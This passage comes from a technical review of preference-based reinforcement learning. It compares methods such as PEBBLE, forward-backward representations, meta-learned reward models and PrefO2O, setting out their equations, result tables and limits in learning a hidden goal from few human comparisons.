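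PEBBLE's agents matched agents trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks after 1,400 answers from a synthetic teacher. Lee and colleagues also tried budgets of 400 and 700 answers on these tasks. They used 2,500 to 10,000 answers for four robot-arm tasks, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and for sweeping a puck into a hole. When they answered the questions themselves, they taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers and the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. OpenAI's backflip in 2017 had taken about 900 answers, but PEBBLE differs from that system in several ways, so exploration can explain only part of the reduction.

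Exploration can fail by producing the wrong kind of variety. In a task with a puck, the state includes the positions of the hand and the puck. If random movement never brings the hand into contact with the puck, the puck stays still, but the hand can keep earning reward by moving to new positions. A teacher comparing these clips could prefer the ones in which the hand is nearer the puck, but could not indicate where the puck should go, because it doesn't move in any of them. The large feedback budgets for the puck and drawer tasks are consistent with this explanation, although Lee and colleagues did not test it.

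A milder version of this problem affects the point mass. Its state includes velocity, so being at the same position at two different speeds counts as variety, even though the target depends only on position.

### Learning what an action leads to

PEBBLE's reward model learns only from the clips the teacher has compared. The replay buffer holds far more data. Each transition in it records what followed an action, and nobody has to label it. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) used these transitions to train most of the reward model.

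In this design, one network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and a third combines the two codes into a single vector. A simple layer is trained to predict the code of the next state from this vector. The reward is a linear function of the same vector, and the program fits this function to the teacher's answers with the usual loss. The program trains on transitions before each round of questions, including the first.

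The method should need fewer comparisons because it gives similar vectors to actions with similar results. For example, many combinations of joint movements tip a walker forward onto its face. If their vectors are close together, an answer that lowers the predicted reward for one combination also lowers it for the others.

Metcalf and colleagues added this to PEBBLE, keeping its exploration phase, and used a perfect synthetic teacher. Their score is the agent's reward divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training, so agents that learn early score higher.

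| | PEBBLE, 50 answers | With next-state prediction, 50 answers | PEBBLE, 200 answers | PEBBLE, 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

According to the paper's abstract, 50 answers do as well as 500 did before. By this measure, that is true only for the four-legged robot. On the cheetah, 50 answers did as well as about 200 had before, and on the walker, as well as between 200 and 500. The figure of 0.83 is uncertain, because the main results give 0.31 for the same condition and 0.83 for a rival method listed next to it. The main results have probably swapped the two, since the appendix gives 0.83 for this condition and the discussion gives a range of 65–85%.

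Metcalf and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from predicting the next state or from extra training of any kind. In experiments with camera images, they replaced next-state prediction with a task unrelated to movement, matching an image to a distorted copy of itself. With 50 answers on the walker, image matching left the score at PEBBLE's 0.06, while next-state prediction raised it to between 0.18 and 0.28. With 1,000 answers, image matching raised the score from 0.11 to 0.46, and next-state prediction raised it to between 0.61 and 0.68.

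They also froze some of the finished reward models and trained new policies on them. On the four-legged robot, with more than 200 answers, the new policies learned even faster than policies trained on the true reward. The reward model was therefore useful beyond the policy it was trained with, unlike the adversarial models in Gleave and colleagues' maze.

The results for robot arms are weaker. On the button-pressing task with 2,500 answers, PEBBLE scored 0.37, the full method scored 0.49, and the new arrangement of networks without next-state prediction scored 0.58. The new arrangement alone stayed ahead of the full method at every budget up to 20,000 answers. The runs varied too much to prove that prediction did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Prediction clearly mattered on the four-legged robot, where the full method scored 1.10 with 500 answers and the new arrangement alone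 scored 0.63.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of variety in the arm's transitions, where consecutive states look much alike. One of their two training objectives rewards the network when its predicted code points in the same direction as the actual code. A network can satisfy this perfectly by giving every state the same code, and on the arm tasks it often did. The other objective, used for the results in the table, requires the network to pick out the true next state from a batch of others, which is impossible if all the codes are equal. This objective still can't make up for experience missing from the buffer. If the puck never moves there, the network can predict every next state without representing what would move it.

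### A policy for every goal

With *forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, an agent learns a policy for each possible goal in advance. A vector $z$ represents the goal, and $\pi_z$ is the policy for that goal. Inferring the goal then means finding the right $z$.

The method starts from a prediction about visits. Let $M^z(s,a,s')$ be the expected number of future visits to $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi_z$ afterwards, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$ per step. If the reward depends only on the state, the expected return is

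$$Q^z(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^z(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

The visits depend on how the body moves and on the policy, and the reward enters only at the end. To make the sum manageable, two networks approximate the visits as a product,

$$M^z(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the recorded data at $s'$. The *forward* network $F$ describes where the agent is heading, and the *backward* network $B$ describes a place it might arrive at. Substituting this into the sum gives

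$$Q^z(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big]$$

So the reward function enters only through the vector $z_r$. The policy $\pi_z$ picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, so $\pi_{z_r}$ is the best policy for the reward $r$ if the approximation holds.

Suppose that pretraining in the square has produced a $B$ with three components, $\sqrt3\,p_x$, $\sqrt3\,p_y$ and $2.37(\lVert p\rVert^2 - \tfrac23)$. If the data cover the square evenly, each component averages zero and has a mean square of 1. Under the squared-distance reward, the target at (−0.75, 0.8) then has $z_r \approx (-0.87, 0.92, -0.42)$, and one in the opposite corner, at (0.75, −0.8), has $z_r \approx (0.87, -0.92, -0.42)$. Real networks learn their own components, which are usually harder to interpret.

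Pretraining uses the same kind of recursion as the critic in soft actor-critic, with visits in place of rewards. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ and a state $s^\dagger$ drawn at random from the data, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^\dagger) - \gamma \bar F(s',\pi_z(s'),z)^\top \bar B(s^\dagger)\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\big]$$

where the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The first term makes the visits predicted from $s$ agree with those predicted from $s'$. The second raises the prediction for the state that actually came next. A further loss keeps the components of $B$ distinct by pushing the average of $B(s)B(s)^\top$ towards the identity matrix.

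Training uses no observed rewards, but the program has to choose values of $z$ to train on, and each $z$ stands for some reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the method "pseudo reward-free". Some goals may also not be captured by any $z$. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) describes a case where the best policy is to choose actions uniformly at random, and even an exact forward-backward representation may fail to produce it. A teacher who wanted the point mass to spend equal time in all parts of the square could have a similar problem.

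### Searching for the goal with comparisons

With known rewards, $z_r$ is a simple average. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* shows how to find it from comparisons, in a method called FB-PbRL. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the components of $B$, so that $r(s) = B(s)^\top\psi$ for some weights $\psi$. Then

$$z = \mathbb{E}\big[B(s)B(s)^\top\big]\psi = H\psi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi = H^{-1}z$$

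if $H$ is invertible. Write $b_\sigma$ for the average of $B$ over a segment of $k$ steps. The segment's total reward is $k\,b_\sigma^\top H^{-1}z$. Dividing by $k$, which amounts to comparing average rewards, and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P[A \succ B] = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-z^\top H^{-1}(b_A-b_B)\big)}$$

Because pretraining pushes $H$ towards the identity, it drops out. When the teacher prefers A, the loss is

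$$\ell(z) = \log\big(1+e^{-z^\top d}\big), \qquad d = b_A - b_B$$

Minimising this loss turns $z$ towards the preferred clip and away from the rejected one. The only unknowns are the 50 or 100 numbers in $z$, compared with two coordinates for a target in the square and many thousands of weights for a reward network.

In the example, suppose the teacher prefers a clip resting at (−0.5, 0) to one resting at (0.5, 0). Then $d = (-1.73, 0, 0)$. Starting from $z = (0,0,0)$, where the predicted probability is one half, a gradient step of size 1 gives $z = (-0.87, 0, 0)$. The predicted reward is then $-1.5\,p_x$, which increases towards the left everywhere in the square. This one comparison has changed the predicted reward in places neither clip showed, and the agent already has a policy, $\pi_z$, for going there.

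The loss is also convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum above the lowest value. For a single answer, the matrix of second derivatives is $P(1-P)\,dd^\top$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the teacher's answer. This matrix is positive semidefinite, so the loss never curves downwards, and adding up many answers preserves that property. The argument requires $B$ to stay fixed, because otherwise $z^\top d$ is a product of two unknowns and the guarantee is lost. Strictly, the guarantee is also lost in the implemented version, which rescales $z$ to a fixed length after every step, because vectors of a fixed length form a sphere, which is not a convex set.

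The paper bounds the value lost by the resulting policy. One part of the bound shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of answers, and grows when the compared clips do not differ in every direction of $B$. If every clip in the example lay on the horizontal line through the centre, the second component of $d$ would always be zero, and the agent could not learn from any number of answers whether the target was up or down. The other part is the error of the pretrained networks, which more answers cannot reduce.

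A more obvious approach is to fit a reward network to the answers in the usual way and calculate $z_r$ from its predictions. The paper reports a test of this on a walker that had to run or flip. The predictions bunched in the middle of the true range, and policies chosen this way earned substantially less than policies chosen with the true rewards. The predictions also failed to follow the pattern of the true rewards, so $z_r$ pointed in the wrong direction. If the network had only shrunk every reward by the same factor, the bunching would have been harmless, because $z_r$ would have been shorter but kept its direction.

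### Why is the search not enough?

The fifty or a hundred numbers in $z$ must represent every goal the body might be given, and pretraining takes place before the goal is known. It uses values of $z$ drawn partly at random and partly from recorded states. The $z$ that best fits the teacher's answers can therefore be far from the vector $b_\sigma$ of every recorded clip, as it was for a walking task in the paper, and the policy for that $z$ may be poor.

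FB-PbRL deals with this by fine-tuning. It alternates between improving $z$ on the comparisons and retraining the networks for the current $z$, and also uses the comparisons to adjust $B$. Fine-tuning gives up convexity but lets the networks specialise in one goal. The paper tested both versions on 5,000 recorded episodes per body, collected by a novelty-seeking agent. A synthetic teacher answered 2,000 comparisons per task. The table gives average returns over four tasks for each body, and the maximum is about 1,000. OPRL is a rival method that fits a reward model and chooses which comparisons to request.

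| | OPRL | Search for $z$ only | Search and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 276 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 337 | 69 | 571 |

The paper lists the cheetah's average in the second column as 345, but the four cheetah scores in that column average 424. Searching without fine-tuning beat OPRL on the three bodies with legs and failed on the point mass. A suitable policy for the point mass was apparently available, but the search didn't find the right $z$, since a forward-backward model that calculated $z_r$ from the true rewards of 10,000 recorded steps averaged 399 there.

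Fine-tuning with a conventional reward network did worse than fine-tuning directly on the comparisons, scoring 537 on the cheetah and 714 on the four-legged robot.

The number of comparisons mattered little. On the four-legged robot, cutting them from 2,000 to 200 lowered the average return by only about 10%. Return also declined gradually on the walker, but below 500 comparisons the method fell slightly behind PSM, which pretrains without rewards and was then given the true rewards. On a button-pressing task with 200 human answers, the method succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for one that learns from ranked lists, so pretraining made no measurable difference in that test.

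Pretraining reduces the number of preference answers the agent needs, but it does not reduce total computation. For the four walker tasks together, FB-PbRL took 18.5 hours of pretraining and 50 hours of fine-tuning, while OPRL took 44 hours in total. The same pretraining can be reused for every later task with the same body, and on the walker about an hour of fine-tuning was enough to overtake the strongest rival.

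### The room that nobody visited

The point mass results show most clearly where this kind of pretraining fails. The mass starts in the top left room of a four-room maze, and each task puts the goal in a different room. The last two columns give results for methods that received true rewards for 10,000 steps: the forward-backward model without comparisons, and RLDP, another form of reward-free pretraining.

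| Goal | OPRL | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned | Forward-backward, true rewards | RLDP, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 558 | 927 | 490 | 890 |
| Top right | 400 | 598 | 761 | 796 |
| Bottom left | 339 | 753 | 107 | 805 |
| Bottom right | 53 | 6 | 236 | 193 |

Every method did badly in the bottom right room, including those that knew the reward, so better answers to the comparisons would probably not have solved the problem. The paper attributes this to the recordings, which concentrate on the top left room and contain very little from the bottom right. Since $z_r$ averages $B(s)\,r(s)$ over recorded states, a goal in a room with hardly any recorded states hardly affects it. The comparisons have the same gap, so in most pairs both clips earn almost no reward and the synthetic teacher has to choose between them on tiny differences.

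Testing whether a weighted sum of the components of $B$ can reproduce the true reward is a common check, but it would have missed this problem. The paper found tiny errors for the point mass, the smallest being 0.0004 for the bottom right goal, and takes them as evidence that $B$ can represent these rewards. But when almost no recorded state earns a reward, predicting zero everywhere also gives a tiny error, so the lowest error and the lowest return may well both result from the scarcity of rewarded states.

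The data can be missing actions as well as places. The pretraining loss evaluates $F$ at the action that $\pi_z$ would choose, even if nobody recorded that action in that state. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the networks then extrapolate, and that the errors can spread through the recursion. If the recordings contain no contact with the puck, they have neither the push nor the places it would lead to, so no value of $z$ can be expected to produce the push.

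The remedy is to collect better recordings. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) trains several forward networks and sends the agent where their predictions differ, because the model can learn most there. It reports that this method needs less experience than other ways of exploring. FB-PbRL also has a version that gathers its own data while it learns. On the four-legged robot, that version averaged 665, against 284 for an on-policy method with a conventional reward model, but the paper gives no result for this version on the maze, where the missing data hurt performance most.

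## Does practice on other goals make a new goal easier to infer?

Exploration can teach an agent how its body moves, but not what kind of reward to expect. In the point mass task, every reward has the same shape and differs only in where it peaks. If the reward model started with that shape, it would only have to learn the peak's location from the answers.

Hejna and Sadigh pretrain the reward model on comparisons about other goals. Most earlier work tried to reduce the number of human answers needed by asking better questions, whereas their method adds data from other goals. The policy still learns each new goal from scratch. Hejna and Sadigh expect policies to be harder to adapt than reward models, because fitting a reward model to answers is ordinary supervised learning, but they did not test any method that adapts a policy.

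### A starting point that adapts quickly

Training one reward network on the pooled comparisons from all the earlier goals would not be enough. If one clip shows the left of the square and the other shows the right, the teacher prefers the first for some targets and the second for others. No single reward function fits both answers, so the network would tend to give both sides about the same reward.

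Hejna and Sadigh instead use *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), a 2017 method that looks for network weights from which a few steps of gradient descent lead to good performance on a new task. Let $\mathcal{D}_i$ be the comparisons about earlier goal $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the usual cross-entropy loss. The *inner update* adapts the reward model to that goal:

$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha\nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi,\mathcal{D}_i)$$

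The *outer update* changes the starting weights $\psi$ to reduce the loss that remains after the inner update:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\nabla_\psi\sum_i \mathcal{L}(\psi_i',\mathcal{D}_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The starting weights do not have to fit any goal, as long as they are a short step away from weights that do. By the chain rule, goal $i$ contributes

$$\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2_\psi\mathcal{L}(\psi,\mathcal{D}_i)\big)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi_i',\mathcal{D}_i)$$

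to the outer gradient. The second factor is the gradient at the adapted weights, and the first accounts for the fact that moving the starting weights also changes the inner step. In practice, each outer update uses four goals, with 32 comparisons per goal for the inner update and 32 for the outer one. The program learns the inner step sizes as well.

A very small reward model shows what there is to learn. Let

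$$\hat r(p) = -a\lVert p\rVert^2 + b\cdot p$$

which is highest at $b/(2a)$. Suppose the earlier goals are spread evenly around the centre of the square. The curvature is the same for all of them, so pretraining can set $a=1$. No value of $b$ suits every goal, so $b$ starts at zero and the peak starts at the centre. If the teacher now prefers (−0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0), an inner step with $\alpha=1$ moves the peak to (−0.25, 0). If the teacher then prefers (0, 0.5) to (0, −0.5), a second step moves it to (−0.25, 0.25). Without pretraining, $a$ might start near zero, and the same answers would give a reward that keeps rising all the way to the top left corner.

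After each round of questions, Hejna and Sadigh reset the model to its pretrained weights and fit it again to all the answers so far. They take at most 40 inner steps, then continue with an ordinary optimiser if the model still gets fewer than 95% of the answers right. The reset matters because MAML prepares only the starting weights for quick adaptation. Weights already fitted to the first six answers may be a poor starting point for fitting the next thirty.

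One baseline starts from the pretrained weights but never resets to them. On robot-arm tasks, it generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method, so the pretrained weights and the reset both seem to have helped.

### Sixteen practice goals and 36 answers

For the point mass, Hejna and Sadigh chose 16 practice targets whose coordinates were 0, ±0.5 or ±1. For each target, they collected 25,000 steps of random actions and had a synthetic teacher answer 4,000 comparisons between ten-step segments. Random actions are enough because the mass starts each episode at a random position, so the data can cover the whole square.

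A person then taught the agent the new target at (−0.75, 0.8) by answering 36 comparisons, six at a time, with 20,000 steps of practice between rounds. The first round used random pairs of clips. In later rounds, the program chose pairs on which three reward networks disagreed.

The same experiment was run on Reacher, the two-jointed arm, with the target removed from the arm's observations. There were 12 practice targets, four at each of three distances from the arm's base, again with 25,000 random steps and 4,000 synthetic comparisons each. The person answered 48 comparisons about the new target.

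On both tasks, the pretrained method reached a higher true return than PEBBLE with the same number of answers. Hejna and Sadigh show the returns as learning curves, without final figures or final distances to the target, so the result is better evidence for which method did better than for how precisely either located the goal. Each method had only two runs, and one expert user trained them all. By the 28th question about the point mass, the pretrained method was showing clips closer to the target than PEBBLE was, as one would expect if its agent had already found roughly the right area.

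When the reward is known to be a distance, picking out one of 400 cells takes at least nine answers. Thirty-six answers is four times that minimum, but the minimum doesn't allow for the person's possible mistakes or for skipped questions, which counted towards the 36. The comparison suggests that pretraining had supplied much of what the distance assumption supplies.

The new targets were not among the practice targets but were similar to them. The point mass's new target is 0.32 from each of two positions, (−1, 1) and (−0.5, 1), on the grid that supplied the practice targets. On Reacher, Hejna and Sadigh give the new target as (5.5, 0.8). If 5.5 is an angle in radians, this is 315 degrees, the same direction as a practice target at radius 0.66. The experiments therefore show that the method can interpolate between practice goals. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training from scratch would work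 better for a goal very different from all the practice goals, but they did not test how different it would have to be.

The experiments also don't include a comparison with a model that assumes the reward depends on distance to the goal and infers only the goal's two coordinates. On the point-mass task, that model would need no pretraining and might well need fewer answers. Pretraining is more valuable when nobody can write down the general form of the reward.

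### Does it work for other teachers?

Three more people repeated the Reacher experiment, for a total of four users, all familiar with robot learning. Each user trained one agent with pretraining and one with PEBBLE, giving 48 answers to each. The pretrained agent did better for every user.

The pretrained agents' performance declined only when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. This threshold is approximate because there was only one pretrained agent per user. It is plausible, though, because finding one cell in 400 takes at least 46 answers at 75% accuracy, close to the 48 that each agent received.

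The expert user trained four point mass agents at once, two with each method, in about 22 minutes. The user answered 144 questions in that time, or one about every nine seconds, including time spent waiting for the agents to practise. Training the four Reacher agents took about 28 minutes.

### Speeds, barriers and robot arms

The hidden goal can also be a speed. In one experiment, the running cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second, with the true reward

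$$r = -|v-v^*| - \lVert a\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is its speed, $v^*$ the target speed and $a$ its action. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained the reward model on ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75, including 1.25 and 1.75 on either side of the target. With pretraining, the agent's performance levelled off after about 100 synthetic answers, however they spaced the questions. PEBBLE did not come close with 1,000. Here the baseline without the reset did almost as well as the full method, so nearly all of the advantage came from the pretrained weights.

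The size of the gap is less certain. Hejna and Sadigh turned off PEBBLE's exploration phase in all their experiments because it helped little on robot arms. They acknowledge that it helps with locomotion, so PEBBLE might have done better on the cheetah with exploration turned on.

They also compared their method with Recursive Classification of Examples, which learns from examples of successful states instead of comparisons. On the cheetah, 200 states from an expert policy gave a worse final result than 200 comparisons. When they used random states and changed only the recorded speed to the target speed, performance collapsed, because those states did not show how the joints should move. In a larger square with a barrier across the middle, the example-based method failed. After practice on ten other targets beyond the barrier, an agent using the pretrained reward model performed nearly as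 well as one trained on the true reward.

The largest experiment used ten Meta-World tasks as practice goals, each with 25 variations in where objects started and had to end up. The six new tasks involved different actions, such as opening a drawer or closing a window. Hejna and Sadigh set the number of comparisons for each task at a twentieth of the largest number PEBBLE had used, so synthetic teachers answered between 200 and 2,500 per task. Over five runs per task, the agents succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all of the new tasks. They matched agents trained on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE learned no useful policy with so few comparisons.

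Halving the number of answers again made little difference on three tasks: closing a window, unlocking a door and sweeping a puck into a hole. Choosing questions by disagreement clearly helped with opening a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks.

The pretrained agent also learned to close a window after 64 answers from a human expert, while PEBBLE failed completely. Pretraining may have made the questions easier. It led the arm towards objects, so the expert was comparing an open window with a closed one, whereas PEBBLE's clips often showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. The expert skipped fewer questions and answered more accurately with the pretrained method, so the two methods did not receive equally good answers.

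### How close did the real arm get?

To test the method outside simulation, Hejna and Sadigh trained policies for a Franka Panda arm to reach a hidden position or push a block to one. Synthetic teachers answered 200 comparisons for each reaching goal and 2,000 for each pushing goal. All the training took place in simulation, and the policies then ran on the real arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal in centimetres:

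| | With pretraining | PEBBLE | Success radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 ± 4.1 | 10.5 ± 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.9 ± 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 ± 17.5 | 28.0 ± 6.5 | 5 |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 ± 3.5 | 17.3 ± 9.7 | 5 |

Pretraining reduced the average error in all four cases, but every average is still larger than the success radius Hejna and Sadigh set. For the second pushing goal, it is only 0.6 cm too large. For the first pushing goal, the spread in the errors is nearly as large as their average, so some attempts probably ended much nearer the goal than others.

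Some of the error in these distances may come from the policy or from differences between the simulated and real arm, so they do not show how accurately the reward model had located the goal. Hejna and Sadigh think the second pushing goal was easier for both methods because the cameras tracked the block better on that side of the table. Finding the position with the highest predicted reward in simulation would have separated the reward model's errors from those other sources.

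### Who answers the practice questions?

The savings on the new goal depend on a much larger number of answers about earlier goals:

| | Practice goals | Practice comparisons per goal | Total | Comparisons for the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 16 | 4,000 | 64,000 | 36 |
| Reacher | 12 | 4,000 | 48,000 | 48 |
| Cheetah | 10 | 40,000 | 400,000 | about 100 |
| Real arm, reaching | 75 | 6,000 | 450,000 | 200 |
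| Real arm, pushing | 16 | 20,000 | 320,000 | 2,000 |
| Meta-World | 250 | 6,000 | 1,500,000 | 64–2,500 |

At four seconds per answer, a person would need about 71 hours to answer the practice questions for the point mass. For Meta-World, the method used 4,900 synthetic answers in total on the six new tasks. Twenty times as many would be 98,000, so the method would save about 15,500 answers per task. If people had answered the practice questions too, the method would have needed about 97 new tasks to save as many answers as the practice used.

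In these experiments, the practice answers took almost no effort to collect because a program generated them from known rewards. That is realistic when engineers have already written rewards for many of a robot's tasks. When the earlier policies are available but their rewards are not, Hejna and Sadigh suggest either inferring the rewards or assuming that each policy does better on its own task than policies trained for other tasks. They did not try either approach.

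Good practice data can also require trained policies. Random movement was enough for the point mass and reaching tasks. For the pushing task, Hejna and Sadigh first trained policies for 16 goals and recorded their behaviour. For Meta-World, they used the scripted expert policies that come with the benchmark.

Practice can also constrain the reward model too much, and Hejna and Sadigh cite closing a door as an example. The easiest way to close the door is to slam the arm into it, and PEBBLE made some progress that way with 100 human answers. The pretrained reward model gave more reward for gripping the handle first, which is useful on many tasks but unnecessary on this one.

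### Which part of the old reward should stay?

Even after a reset to pretrained weights, training on a few new answers can damage what the model learned earlier. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) studied robots that could already do a task and had to learn a new style of doing it. For example, a robot arm that could close a drawer had to learn to do it without moving to the left side of the table. When they fine-tuned the whole reward model on the new comparisons, it often overfitted to the style and lost what it had learned about the original task, which they call *catastrophic reward forgetting*.

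Their remedy is to freeze the old weights and learn a small correction. If $W_0$ is the weight matrix of a layer with input $x$, the layer's output becomes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices. For a 256 by 256 layer, $W_0$ has 65,536 entries. With the width of 16 that Marta and colleagues used, $A$ and $B$ have 8,192 between them. $B$ starts at zero, so the reward model initially gives the same predictions as before.

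In simulation, a synthetic teacher answered 20 to 400 comparisons, about 10% of them wrongly. Three cases with the smaller budgets show the trade-off, with higher returns better in every column:

| | Original task, low-rank | Original task, full fine-tuning | Style, low-rank | Style, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button, 200 answers | 1,044 | 210 | −13 | −22 |
| Close a drawer, 200 answers | 3,576 | 2,971 | −94 | −18 |
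| Walker, 50 answers | 482 | 328 | 633 | 722 |

The low-rank correction preserved the original task better than full fine-tuning in all three cases, but full fine-tuning learned the new style better on the drawer and the walker. On a real four-legged robot that had to follow a person on a particular side, the low-rank correction succeeded in 65% of 20 trials and full fine-tuning in 10%. A third method, which adds artificially labelled comparisons, succeeded in 75% but came close to a collision in 40%, compared with 10% for the low-rank correction.

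Marta and colleagues describe their fine-tuning baseline as akin to Hejna and Sadigh's method, but the baseline starts from a reward model for one task, whereas Hejna and Sadigh's method starts from weights trained with MAML on many tasks. These results therefore do not show that Hejna and Sadigh's method forgets.

A new hidden goal also differs from a new style because the old goal has to go. If the target moves from $g_0$ to $g_1$, the squared-distance reward changes by

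$$2(g_1-g_0)\cdot p + \lVert g_0\rVert^2 - \lVert g_1\rVert^2$$

which is a linear function of position plus a constant. A small correction to the reward is therefore enough in principle, since the curvature can stay and only the slope has to change. But too weak a correction would leave the peak somewhere between the two targets. Marta and colleagues' experiments do not include a moved goal, and they warn that low-rank corrections may not be enough when a model needs large changes.

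### Can an agent adapt without retraining?

Another approach is to train for many goals in advance and use the teacher's answers only to select among them. In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) train a policy that takes a vector $z$ describing the goal as an extra input. A second network predicts which of two clips a teacher would prefer if $z$ described the goal. For a new goal, the program draws a pool of candidate vectors, shows the teacher pairs of clips, and keeps the vector for which the network's predictions disagree with the fewest answers. The policy can then act on that vector without further training.

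Ren and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which some answers are wrong. Suppose the candidates are the four corners of the square, and five answers point left, left, right, up and up. Every corner contradicts at least one answer, so ruling out candidates after one contradiction would leave none. The program instead counts one contradiction for the top left, two for the top right, three for the bottom left and four for the bottom right, and picks the top left because it has the fewest. Ren and colleagues report that their method needs substantially fewer questions than their baselines and tolerates errors substantially better. However, it can only find a goal that some candidate vector represents well.

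*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the explicit search. The method pretrains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on comparisons of behaviour from many goals. For a new goal, the network receives a few comparisons as part of its input and adjusts its output without changing any weights. In one version, each comparison is between two whole episodes. A reward network takes the compared pair as input and assigns rewards to the steps of another episode, and a policy network uses those rewards to choose actions.

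The goal is clearly hidden in one of their two tests, Dark-Room, where an agent searches a 10 by 10 grid for an unknown cell. Dark-Room has 80 practice goals and 20 test goals. The other test, Meta-World's reaching task, has 45 practice goals and five test goals. Both used 5,000 compared pairs of episodes per practice goal, for a total of 400,000 pairs in Dark-Room and 225,000 in the reaching task. At deployment, the network received at most three recorded episodes. On the reaching task, it did considerably better than an agent trained from scratch on the true reward for 1,000 episodes.

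One comparison between two episodes gives at most one bit of information, but identifying one cell among 100 takes 6.6 bits. Much of the rest must therefore have come from the recorded episodes. These were produced by policies that earned about 20%, 40% or 80% of the best return on the new goal, so the episodes tended to head towards it. A person teaching a new goal would not normally have such recordings.

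The reaching result is even harder to interpret, because Dong and colleagues write in their appendix that the agent observes the target position. If so, a policy could succeed by learning to move to the target it sees, without inferring a hidden goal from comparisons.

In a second version, the synthetic teacher compares two actions at every step. On the reaching task, this version beat a method that had access to the true rewards and the best actions. But the agent receives 150 answers in a 150-step episode, each based on how good an action would be if the agent behaved optimally afterwards. It can learn from these answers which way to move, whereas an ordinary comparison only tells it which clip was better. The result is therefore weak evidence that a few ordinary comparisons would be enough.

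### Can old answers replace new ones?

*PrefO2O* goes further and asks for no answers at all about the new task. It starts with 100 human answers for each of a few earlier tasks, usually three, and uses them as follows:

1. One network compresses each clip into a short vector. A second network compresses the difference between the vectors of two compared clips, so that similar preferences from different tasks end up close together.
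2. A reward model learns from the same answers and provides a starting point for the new task.
3. As the agent practises the new task, the program matches its unlabelled pairs of clips to labelled pairs from the earlier tasks. It uses *optimal transport*, which looks for the matching that best preserves the distances within each set.
4. Each new pair receives the label that most of its matches have, weighted by the strength of the match. Labels count for less when the matches disagree or when the pair looks unlike anything in the earlier data.

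For example, if 80% of the weighted vote favours the first clip and the pair is about as familiar as a typical earlier pair, its label gets $0.8\times e^{-1}\approx 0.29$ times the weight of a fully trusted label.

*PEARL* (2023) had already used optimal transport to copy preferences between tasks, but it matched the raw states and actions. On a real robot arm, the newer method stacked cubes in seven out of ten attempts and put an object in a container in six, compared with two and one for *PEARL*. In simulation, it matched or beat agents trained with answers based on the true reward. Its performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when it transferred preferences between different robot arms.

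None of these new tasks required inferring a hidden position in an otherwise identical environment, and the method could not do that. Suppose the point mass's new target is either at the top left or at the bottom right. The earlier answers are the same either way, and so are the agent's unlabelled clips, provided that episodes do not end at the target. The program must therefore assign the same labels, and an agent trained on them cannot reliably reach the target in both cases. The method instead transfers a general preference for good movement. *PrefO2O* finds that its learned preferences are associated with approaching the relevant object, moving directly and, more weakly, moving smoothly. These preferences are very useful when the agent can see the object and most of the task is to reach and use it.

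*PrefO2O* criticises Hejna and Sadigh's approach for needing thousands of answers per practice task and "hundreds to thousands" more for the new one. The second figure is right for their synthetic Meta-World tests, which used 200 to 2,500 answers, and for the two real-arm tasks, but it is too high for their human experiments, which used 36 answers for the point mass, 48 for Reacher, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. The cheetah task also took only about 100. A few dozen answers were enough to beat PEBBLE when the hidden goal was a position in a simple environment.

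The criticism of pretraining is fair, but it understates how many answers pretraining used. *PrefO2O* says the original pretraining required roughly ten thousand answers across ten tasks. The Meta-World experiments used 1.5 million, or 150 times as many.

*PrefO2O* also tested Hejna and Sadigh's method with only 100 practice answers for each source task, usually 300 in all, and 100 human answers about the new task. The method performed poorly throughout, so meta-learning a reward model does not work well on these tasks with so few practice answers, which matters if people have to supply them. The method was designed for much more pretraining, after which 100 answers about a new goal might still be enough.

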